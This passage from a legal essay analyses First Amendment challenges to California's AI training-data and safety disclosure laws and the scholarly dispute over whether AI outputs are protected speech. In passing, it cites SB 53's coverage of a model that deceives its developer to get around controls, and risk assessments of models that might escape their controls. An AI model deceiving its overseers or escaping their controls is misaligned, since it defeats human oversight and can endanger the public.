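Bernal found that the summaries probably were commercial speech because they give people information about a product they might buy or rely on, even though they do not propose a sale. A doctor, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California's real target was the views the company's models express, and quoted a complaint about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases" from the legislature's papers. Bernal traced the phrase to a labour federation that supported the bill. No legislator had said it, and nothing in the statute regulates what a model produces.

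The judge was inclined to think that the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, as Zauderer requires, but he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising, so he applied Central Hudson. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, though he thought later evidence might show that they had little value or that California had asked for too much. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being, because the statute follows the loose phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list.

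Both sides can challenge this reasoning. California can object to the use of Central Hudson, since the Ninth Circuit held in the Berkeley phone case that Zauderer extends beyond preventing deception, and that holding binds trial judges in California. xAI can object to how Bernal applied the test. Once a company makes a plausible First Amendment claim, the government normally has to justify its law, even at the preliminary stage, but Bernal admitted that he could not yet tell whether the summaries went further than necessary and counted that uncertainty against xAI.

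### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief for California with 28 scholars and groups, answers the company's arguments one by one.

xAI's main argument is that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction. Its opponents point out that the Supreme Court case it quotes says commercial speech is "usually" defined that way, and that xAI began its quotation after that word. The company also says that it has no economic reason to publish the summaries, so they cannot be commercial. The brief replies that cigarette makers have no economic reason to print health warnings either. The last reply is persuasive, because a definition that depended on the company's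 wish to speak would exclude most useful disclosures.

xAI has a better point when it cites *X Corp.* and picks out the two topics that ask about purpose: how the data serve the system, and why the developer cleaned them. A reason is closer to an opinion than a number is. The Ninth Circuit said in *X Corp.* that a platform's reasons for its policies differ in kind from the policies. But an engineer who writes that her team removed duplicate web pages to save computing time is not taking part in a political debate. A developer that removed racist text would find the question more awkward, since an honest answer would describe a judgment about racism. Even then the developer would choose the words, and California does not ask about racism specifically.

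Whether the datasets include copyrighted material looks like the hardest question to answer factually, though the brief's summary of xAI's argument does not stress it. For a collection of a billion web pages the answer is almost always yes, but the copyright status of a particular photograph can be a legal dispute. The answer may also help authors who are suing the developer. That makes the duty unwelcome and perhaps costly, but does not make it controversial in the sense that the Supreme Court used in *NIFLA*.

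Whether the summaries do enough good to pass Central Hudson depends on the evidence. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers and two organisations filed a brief saying that hidden training data can conceal personal information, illegal material or benchmark contamination. Contamination means that a model has trained on questions from a test later used to measure it, which makes its score misleadingly high. Buyers have good reason to care about contamination, but a high-level summary may not reveal it. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model, Grok, trained on one of her drawings. She would learn a dataset's source and collection period, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list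 of works. These limited requirements help California show that it asked for no more than necessary, but they also help xAI argue that the law achieves little.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually opposes government control of speech, supported California in a brief filed on July 22. According to the institute's summary, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the brief argues that large technology companies control what the public knows about systems that now shape public debate. The institute wants courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that add accurate information about commercial products, and it sees no undue burden on xAI. In a press statement, *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, one of its lawyers says that the companies building the systems should not also decide what people learn about them. The institute thus defends the regulation by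 relying on the same interest in receiving information that Volokh and others use against restrictions on AI outputs.

California told the Ninth Circuit that its AI disclosure law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). A panel heard xAI's challenge to the law on November 18, 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of the challenge and cited their court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). They had not published a decision by November 28.

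Some supporters of AI regulation fear a broad ruling for xAI. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says that such a ruling could threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which concern frontier models, and perhaps nearly any disclosure law. The last fear seems exaggerated, because a court could find that disclosures about training data are too remote from a sale to be commercial speech without finding the same of food ingredient lists. The threat to the three frontier laws is more credible. They protect people whom a disaster might kill, most of whom will never buy the developer's product, so the disclosures they require are harder to describe as commercial speech than xAI's summaries.

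### The climate ruling

Nine days before the argument, on November 9, 2026, a different Ninth Circuit panel had shown how much may depend on that description when it decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 emissions come from the power it buys. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions from sources outside the company's control, such as its suppliers and customers. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years.

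According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), a divided court allowed the Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they give facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. It found the Scope 3 reports likely unconstitutional because they describe what independent businesses do and are too remotely connected to investment decisions. It also rejected the risk reports under SB 261, which call for subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue. California could have encouraged voluntary reports instead.

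The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which brought the case, called the ruling a victory, while the attorney general's office defended the laws, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The ruling mostly helps California defend AB 2013, because a summary of training data, like a Scope 1 report, describes what the company itself did. The rejection of SB 261 is a bad sign for the state's AI safety law, because a safety framework also describes how a company judges future risks.

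### The safety laws, duty by duty

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, follow and publish a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, which the statute defines roughly as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests for them, reduces the risks and protects its weights from theft. The company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if it explains the removal. SB 53 does not require a model to pass a test before release. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the RAISE Act's requirements as similar.

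The duties differ in how much judgment they require and in who reads the result. The table follows SB 53 except for the last row, an independent audit, which SB 53 doesn't require.

| Duty | Facts or judgments? | Who reads it | Closest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Facts about company policy, though the policy rests on judgments about risk | The public, with redactions | *X Corp.* on existing policies (helps the state); *Sanchez* on risk reports (hurts it) |
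| Publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses | Facts | The public | The AB 2013 ruling (helps) |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments for a new model | Test results are facts, conclusions are judgments | The public, with redactions | *Sanchez* on risk reports (hurts) |
| Summarise the risks of using models inside the company | Mostly judgments | State officials | *NetChoice v. Bonta* (hurts) |
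| Report a critical safety incident | Mostly facts | State officials | *Stolfi* (helps) |
| Hire an independent auditor | The auditor's judgments | Depends on the statute | No close ruling |

California's defense of the safety framework requirement would begin with *X Corp.*, in which the judges thought a law could probably require platforms to publish their existing policies. Leading developers have already published frameworks, so the requirement adds little for them. xAI, for example, released one on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013, according to authorities cited by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. A company with no framework would have a stronger objection, because it would have to form a view about catastrophic risk and then announce it.

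A challenger would compare the framework to the climate risk reports. Both require a company to look ahead and address prescribed topics, but let it decide what to say about them. California could reply that in a framework the company describes what it will do with its own product, such as which tests it will run, whereas in a climate report it estimates how the world's weather and politics will affect its finances. That difference is one of degree. The extent of political disagreement about AI risk would also matter. A court might see little controversy in a company's plan to keep a model from helping someone make nerve gas, but more in its plan to keep a model under human control, since some critics think the danger of losing control is imaginary.

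If strict scrutiny applied, the state would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, so the dispute would be over less restrictive alternatives. *Sanchez* suggests that judges will ask whether voluntary publication would be enough. The many existing voluntary frameworks help a challenger on this question, though they helped California on the question of burden. California's best answer is that a company is free to change or drop a voluntary framework. SB 53 also lets companies change their frameworks, but they have to publish the new version and their reasons for a material change.

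The model reports are easier to divide into facts and judgments. Release dates, supported languages and intended uses are uncontroversial facts, but summaries of risk assessments contain both. "The model answered 43 per cent of the virology questions correctly" is a fact, while "the model does not materially increase the risk of an attack" is a judgment on which experts who have seen the same score may disagree. The law differs from a compulsory cancer warning because it lets the developer reach its own conclusion. However, the California law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* also let businesses reach their own conclusions about risks to children, and the challenge to it still succeeded.

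Requirements to report incidents are likely to survive First Amendment challenges. Under California's SB 53, a developer normally has fifteen days to tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours. Governments have long required companies to report accidents, spills and crashes, and judges have rarely treated these duties as censorship. The judges in *Stolfi* found reporting laws of that general kind commonplace, and in *Riley* the Supreme Court recommended official filings as the gentler way to obtain facts. The commercial speech doctrine is a weaker defense, because a report to an emergency office isn't addressed to customers and is hard to call information about a transaction.

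Developers must still judge whether SB 53 covers some incidents. A theft of weights that leads to someone's death is easy to identify, but the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Lawyers could have argued at length about whether those words applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer's answer would be an opinion, but a narrow one about a specific event, and the developer could describe what happened and add that it doubted the law covered it.

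The summaries of internal risks, which developers must also send to the emergency office, are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. They consist mostly of predictions, and they cover models that the public may never use, so there is no customer to inform. Confidentiality reduces the harm of embarrassment to the company and removes the worry that the state is making it spread a message, but *NetChoice v. Bonta* shows that confidentiality may not be enough. California could argue that the law in that case required online businesses to assess other people's lawful speech, while a developer assessing whether its model might escape its controls is judging equipment. A judge who accepted that distinction could treat the summary like a factory's safety assessment.

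Under an audit requirement, an outside auditor examines the company's tests and records and gives its own opinion, perhaps on whether the company followed its own framework. Making a company hire an auditor and open its files mainly regulates conduct, and the company doesn't have to adopt the auditor's opinion. A law that makes the company publish the opinion itself is harder to defend. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down an order that made a utility put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes. Public companies have published auditors' opinions on their accounts for decades, but those opinions apply settled accounting rules, and no equally settled rules exist for judging the safety of a frontier model. Legislators could avoid the problem by having the auditor file the report with an agency, which could then publish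 it.

A court could rule on the parts of a statute separately. In *Sanchez*, the appeals court sent the emissions law back for the trial judge to decide whether the Scope 3 duty can be separated from the rest. Legislators can make that easier by giving each duty its own section and stating that the others remain in force if a court strikes one down.

### Objections and drafting

FIRE objects to compelled disclosure on principle, warning in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) that bills requiring labels on lawful AI content, or constant notices that a user is talking to a machine, force developers and users to speak for the government. It cites *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal trial judge struck down California's limits on AI-made election content, including the accompanying disclosure requirements.

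*AI & the First Amendment* (2026), a slide presentation to Kentucky legislators, groups watermarks, labels, risk assessments and notices together and cites *NetChoice v. Bonta* for the claim that courts often reject disclosures that are subjective, editorial or too burdensome. That summary of the cases is fair, but the grouping hides important differences. A mandatory label on a parody alters the parody, whereas a developer can report its test scores on a separate web page without changing its product. FIRE's objection to government scripts is therefore persuasive for labels on political content but weak for factual reports.

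Enforcing existing laws, as FIRE prefers, would not replace the reports that disclosure laws require. Fraud law punishes a company that lies about its model, but a company can avoid liability by saying nothing, and outsiders can't easily discover what a developer knows about an unreleased system.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, to tie each disclosure to an AI product and its development or use, and to avoid making companies adopt the state's framing of a contested issue. For example, if legislators want people to know whether a model could help someone make a virus, a duty to state whether the model "poses an unacceptable biological risk" would demand a judgment and impose the state's framing. A duty to publish the name, date and result of every biological test the company ran before release would follow all three recommendations.

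A law that requires only factual disclosures may reveal little, because a company that runs no tests has nothing to report, and one that runs easy tests can report good results. The law could require specific tests, which regulates conduct, and then require the company to report the scores. Legislators would have to choose the tests carefully, because a bad test produces a misleading number, and the Ninth Circuit does not treat a literally true statement as factual if it is misleading. They might also want officials to see the most sensitive results before the public does, so that attackers cannot use the report to choose a model. Reporting to officials first would make the duty less like commercial speech and more like an ordinary report to a regulator.

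The advice to compel only facts fits AB 2013 better than it fits laws on catastrophic risk. The most valuable thing a developer can tell the public about such risk may be what its own experts fear, which is a judgment. Legislators who follow the advice strictly will get test scores without the experts' interpretation. They could recover some of that interpretation by protecting employees who speak up, as SB 53 does for those who report catastrophic dangers. This avoids the problem of compelled speech because the employees choose to speak.

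### Federal pressure on state laws

The Trump administration has taken up the First Amendment argument against state AI laws. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order alone cannot overturn a state law. A federal lawsuit would have to rest on the Constitution or an act of Congress, and it could combine the speech argument with a claim that a state is regulating the national market.

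Companies can also sue without federal help. On April 9, 2026, xAI filed a separate suit against Colorado's AI Act, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *xAI Takes AI Transparency Fight to 9th Circuit* (2026). As passed in 2024, the act required developers of systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination and to publish a statement on how they manage that risk. A required statement about discrimination is closer to the reports in *X Corp.* than anything AB 2013 requires, so Colorado's law would be harder to defend under the First Amendment.

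A national disclosure rule would raise the same First Amendment question as state laws. Members of both parties in the House have introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules on training data and methods for high-impact models. The December order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Either rule would replace several sets of paperwork with one, but a company could challenge it under the same tests, and a federal rule that required companies to state judgments would be as vulnerable as a state one.

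The Supreme Court may settle some of this through the Oregon drug case. The manufacturers have asked it to review *Stolfi*, the ruling Bernal relied on when he called xAI's summaries commercial speech. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case. A brief against Oregon would help the administration's campaign against state AI laws, but it would also give companies an argument against federal agencies' disclosure rules.

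## Why free-speech scholars and safety-focused researchers disagree

Precedent often leaves a judge free to choose between a lenient test and a demanding one. Two lawyers who agree about how an AI model works can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same law. Which test they favor depends partly on beliefs that no case can settle, such as whether officials or AI systems are the greater danger.

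### Officials and catastrophes

Barthold most fears government control over what models tell people. He recalls Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, in which a totalitarian regime removes books from a library and replaces old histories with new ones. He thinks a state could rewrite a chatbot in the same way, only faster and without anyone noticing. For example, a user who asked for help with a petition might get a weaker argument.

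Barthold addresses conservatives and liberals separately and asks each to imagine their opponents controlling what AI models say. In July 2025, an executive order required the models that federal agencies use to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and called diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology. Barthold thinks the order might be constitutional because it covers only the government's own use. Without First Amendment protection for AI outputs, he argues, a president could impose the same rule on everyone's chatbot.

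Salib worries about harms that no court could repair. He accepts that lawsuits can deter small and moderate harms, because a company that expects to pay for damage will take more care. But a company whose model helped cause a pandemic could never pay for the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. He therefore argues that the law has to act before the harm occurs. Writing in 2024, he cited an AI system that identified 40,000 lethal molecules in six hours, including new ones deadlier than the nerve agent VX, and a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent. He acknowledged that no system then in existence was likely to cause large-scale destruction on its own.

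In a footnote, Barthold calls the danger of a superhuman AI that wants to harm people "such a speculative concern" that he hardly knows what to do with it. He compares acting on it to stripping newspapers of their rights in case a Bond villain secretly takes them all over. He adds that a stronger government would only give a malicious AI something more useful to capture. This answers just one of Salib's concerns, because a terrorist who uses a model to make a chemical weapon doesn't need the model to be superhuman or to have aims of its own. But Salib's survey is weak evidence, because researchers have no past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against.

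Barthold and Salib both fear irreversible harm. In the hydrogen bomb case, Judge Warren reasoned that a later court could correct a mistaken act of censorship. Barthold's library suggests an answer to Warren, since readers cannot ask a court to restore a passage they don't know is missing. Salib would reply that nobody can reverse a pandemic either. A judge therefore cannot choose which mistake to risk based on irreversibility alone, and also needs some estimate of how likely each one is.

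Salib distrusts some governments with AI, and warns that China might fully automate its oppression of the Uyghurs, from surveillance to enforcement. The two sides disagree over whether American officials can gain power over weapons instructions without also gaining power over opinions. The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports Barthold's distrust of official discretion, because officials issued it without criteria or a hearing. It is weaker evidence that officials use safety concerns to control opinions, since the danger they cited was hacking.

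A rule that AI outputs are not speech could also affect people who never use AI. Branum points out in Lawfare that Congress has considered repealing Section 230. If it did, websites would be liable for much of what they host, and under such a rule the risk would be highest for AI-generated text. Websites would therefore have a strong reason to find out which of their users are human.

### The comparison with Lochner

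In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours of work a week, because it interfered with their freedom of contract. Judges used similar reasoning against other economic laws for about thirty years. The Court abandoned that approach in the late 1930s and now upholds economic regulation on almost any rational ground.

Some scholars argue that companies now use the First Amendment to challenge regulation, as they once used liberty of contract. Shanor (2016) calls this "the new Lochner". She argues that the First Amendment has "near total deregulatory potential" because nearly everything people do involves communication. She also argues that agencies have moved from direct commands to lighter methods, which look more like regulation of speech. For the same reason, California's SB 53, which mainly requires reports, is easier to attack as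 compelled speech than the stricter SB 1047 would have been.

Atkinson and colleagues warn that if merely communicating information were protected speech, "virtually nothing could be meaningfully regulated", or the government would face endless lawsuits. They say that people have compared AI to fire, electricity, the steam engine and the printing press, and that none of these has First Amendment protection. The printing press is a poor example, because the First Amendment names the press and the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on its ink. In Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, the law professor Alexander Tsesis warns that treating models as protected speakers would subject rules on transparency, data and safety to strict scrutiny. Free-speech scholars mostly claim rights for developers and users rather than for models, but this could have much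 the same effect on those rules.

In *LLMs and SCOTUS*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that the Supreme Court has given the government almost complete freedom to regulate the economy for over 80 years, while protection for expression has probably never been stronger. Limits on regulating "the Artificial Intelligence industry" are therefore hard to find, he argues, but easier to find once one remembers that its main products are large *language* models. Critics of the new Lochner fear that redescribing economic activity as speech could limit regulation this much.

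Free-speech scholars reply that they want to protect only what models say. Barthold would let the state regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. He tells progressives that they can support labour protections and strong antitrust enforcement while treating AI outputs as speech. Coleman, in slides for Kentucky legislators, points to existing laws on fraud, defamation, consumer protection and discrimination, and advises against special regulatory regimes for AI. Lyons stresses that protection does not mean immunity, and would ask what a regulation seeks to do and how enforcing it would affect speech. Defenders of wide coverage can add that the Constitution explicitly protects the freedom of speech but does not mention a general freedom of contract.

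These replies show that First Amendment coverage of AI outputs would not bring back *Lochner*, since a court could protect a chatbot's answers and still enforce limits on working hours at the company that runs it. They are less reassuring about businesses that sell words, because as chatbots take over more legal, medical and financial advice, more of the economy moves to the protected side of Barthold's line. He also leaves less room for disclosure rules than his list of permitted regulations suggests. He accepts food labels and most disclosures to investors, but would apply strict scrutiny to a Florida bill that would have made companion chatbots remind children every hour that they are not human.

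Narrowing the First Amendment to exclude companies would also be difficult. *From Gods to Google* (2025), a *Yale Law Journal* article co-written by University of Colorado law professor Margot Kaminski, argues that the Supreme Court's concern for religious speakers helped give companies powerful tools against regulation. It argues that scholars who blame the Court's libertarian turn have missed this cause. For example, the rule against compelled speech protected Jehovah's Witness children from being forced to salute the flag long before xAI used it against California. A court that weakened the rule for xAI would have to explain why it should still protect such children.

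Lakier, a critic of current First Amendment doctrine, wants the amendment to support a public sphere diverse in race and class. She concedes that this would make many free speech cases that are now easy much harder. *First Amendment Coronado-ism* (2025), a blog post, describes the timing of the Lochner debate as ironic. Constitutional lawyers had been warning that free speech claims were displacing ordinary regulation, and then the president began extracting settlements from critical news outlets through what the post calls frivolous defamation suits.

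### Flexible review

Salib expects that safety laws narrowed to survive strict scrutiny would provide far less safety. He thinks lighter tests would leave lawmakers "significant, but not limitless, discretion". An essay introduced on The Volokh Conspiracy argues more broadly that rigid free speech rules strengthen judges at the expense of legislatures. It argues that judges should weigh competing interests openly, because a fixed formula can hide the reasons for a decision.

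Free-speech scholars' best argument against this kind of deference is historical. In *Abrams v. United States* (1919), a decision few lawyers now defend, the Supreme Court upheld prison sentences of up to twenty years for immigrants who had distributed leaflets against American military intervention in Russia.

In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission require broadcasters to give balanced coverage, because the airwaves have room for only a limited number of stations. Barthold argues that officials have since turned this rule, which was meant to widen debate, against the government's critics. He says the commission's current chairman has used powers that exist only because of *Red Lion* to threaten television networks over their late-night shows, and later over their reporting on the war with Iran.

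The example is a stronger argument against broad official discretion than against intermediate scrutiny, under which governments sometimes lose. The *Mandel* standard, which Salib would apply to listeners' claims, is easier to abuse because judges applying it do not look behind the official's stated reason. An official with a partisan motive could pass that test by giving a plausible safety reason. Atkinson and colleagues see a similar danger in rational-basis review, since it seems "trivially easy" to make up a reason to restrict some outputs. They would use a weak form of intermediate scrutiny instead, even though they think outputs are not speech.

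Rigid rules can also reduce protection for speech. If calling something speech will defeat a sensible law, a judge has a reason to deny that it is speech, which leaves the speaker with no protection. In the printed-gun case, Judge Krause refused to hold that the First Amendment covers all code, partly to keep ransomware laws safe from challenge. An intermediate test lets a judge admit that a law burdens speech and still uphold it.

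Free-speech scholars can answer that some laws can survive strict scrutiny. Barthold is "completely open" to a state satisfying it with a law against chatbots that try to persuade a child to commit suicide. Salib also thinks some narrow rules might pass, so the two differ mainly over Salib's wider safety margin.

### How a model works and how people use it

Austin and Levy (2025), who proposed the speech certainty test, call the way an algorithm works "constitutionally significant". They warn that protecting the output of machine learning would depart radically from centuries of law. Part of their evidence, as Atkinson and colleagues report, is that founding-era dictionaries defined speech as the outward expression of something already in the speaker's mind. Salib also relies on technical facts about training.

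A test based on such facts can change with the technology. Atkinson and colleagues list an inability to make significant innovations as one way models differ from people, and they would have to revise that list as models improve. They also allow that a machine might one day have real intentions and that its outputs could then be protected. Engineers could therefore change what the First Amendment covers by building a different kind of model, even if people used it for the same purposes.

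Kaminski and Jones (2024), in *Constructing AI Speech*, think it is a mistake to ask whether AI "disrupts" the law. The question assumes that lawmakers can only react to a fixed technology, when the law also helps shape what a technology is. They study how four areas of law treat AI, including First Amendment doctrine, content moderation and risk regulation, and find that AI's lack of human intent is a problem only in First Amendment law. They want policymakers to decide which values to serve before choosing a legal approach.

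Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that a blood thinner is safe to take with aspirin, although the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. A consumer protection agency would ask whether the company misled its customers, and a risk regulator would ask how often such errors occur and how to reduce them. Neither question depends on whether anyone meant to make the false claim. A Jotwell review makes a similar point about defamatory chatbot answers by pairing two articles, one based on negligence and the other on product liability.

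Kaminski and Jones describe lawmaking well, but their method is less useful to a judge. A legislature can choose to treat a chatbot as a risky product, but that choice doesn't bind a court hearing a First Amendment challenge, as Colorado found when it called a counsellor's conversations a treatment. Free-speech scholars would also object to letting lawmakers start with their own values, because the First Amendment exists partly to stop lawmakers from regulating speech that way. FIRE quotes Justice Scalia's statement that the basic principles of free speech "do not vary" with the technology.

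The two groups' views overlap here. Barthold cares about a text's effect on its reader, whatever its origin, so he too thinks the way a model works matters little. FIRE accepts that the same system may be a search engine, a companion or an agent, and that the First Amendment may not apply to each in the same way. Kaminski had earlier written with Toni Massaro and Helen Norton, in *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0*, that the First Amendment may protect speech by a machine that can actually think. That article is compatible with *Constructing AI Speech* because it was mainly about how little existing doctrine depends on a human speaker, while the later article asks lawmakers to look beyond that doctrine.

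### Divisions within each group

Some people who read First Amendment doctrine broadly dislike the result. Benjamin Wittes, a co-founder of Lawfare, wrote in 2023 that people had created the first machines with First Amendment rights. In FIRE's podcast *Does artificial intelligence have free speech rights?*, he called that conclusion "the logical extension of all of our doctrine" and also "repulsive". He fears that the company that owns a machine will become its only regulator. On the same podcast, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology disputed that the result is inevitable, citing Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody*. Wittes agreed that the Supreme Court could declare that its precedents do not cover AI and start again.

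Conservatives are divided as well. John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn argued in *National Affairs* that the First Amendment is for human beings, and that the Supreme Court should reconsider whether business corporations have speech rights. Barthold, who describes himself as rather conservative, asks whether they would be happy to see the government push Fox News around. In *AI's Challenges to Free Speech Doctrine*, Bangert (2025) urges courts to apply free speech principles to AI with caution.

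Safety-focused researchers disagree about how much a safety law burdens speech. Salib places AI outputs at the edge of the First Amendment. Mark and Scher accept that the Amendment likely protects text that people create with a model, and that secrecy rules for AI research could be classic prior restraints. In 2023, before he wrote with Salib, Rozenshtein said that regulating AI would have major First Amendment consequences for users as both speakers and listeners. Salib considers this broadly compatible with his own view, but a judge who gave those consequences more weight than Salib does could strike down laws that he would uphold.

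Almost everyone in both groups agrees that today's models have no constitutional rights, that the government should not ban criticism of itself, and that ordinary law should deal with much of the ordinary harm that AI causes. Salib's case for acting in advance rests mainly on harms too large for any company to pay for. He cites the scholar Gabriel Weil, who thinks courts could adapt tort law to deter even those harms. If Weil is right, lawmakers would have less need for rules before release, and free-speech scholars would have less to fear from licensing. But the First Amendment would still apply because, as FIRE points out, a court that makes a company pay damages for speech is also regulating that speech.
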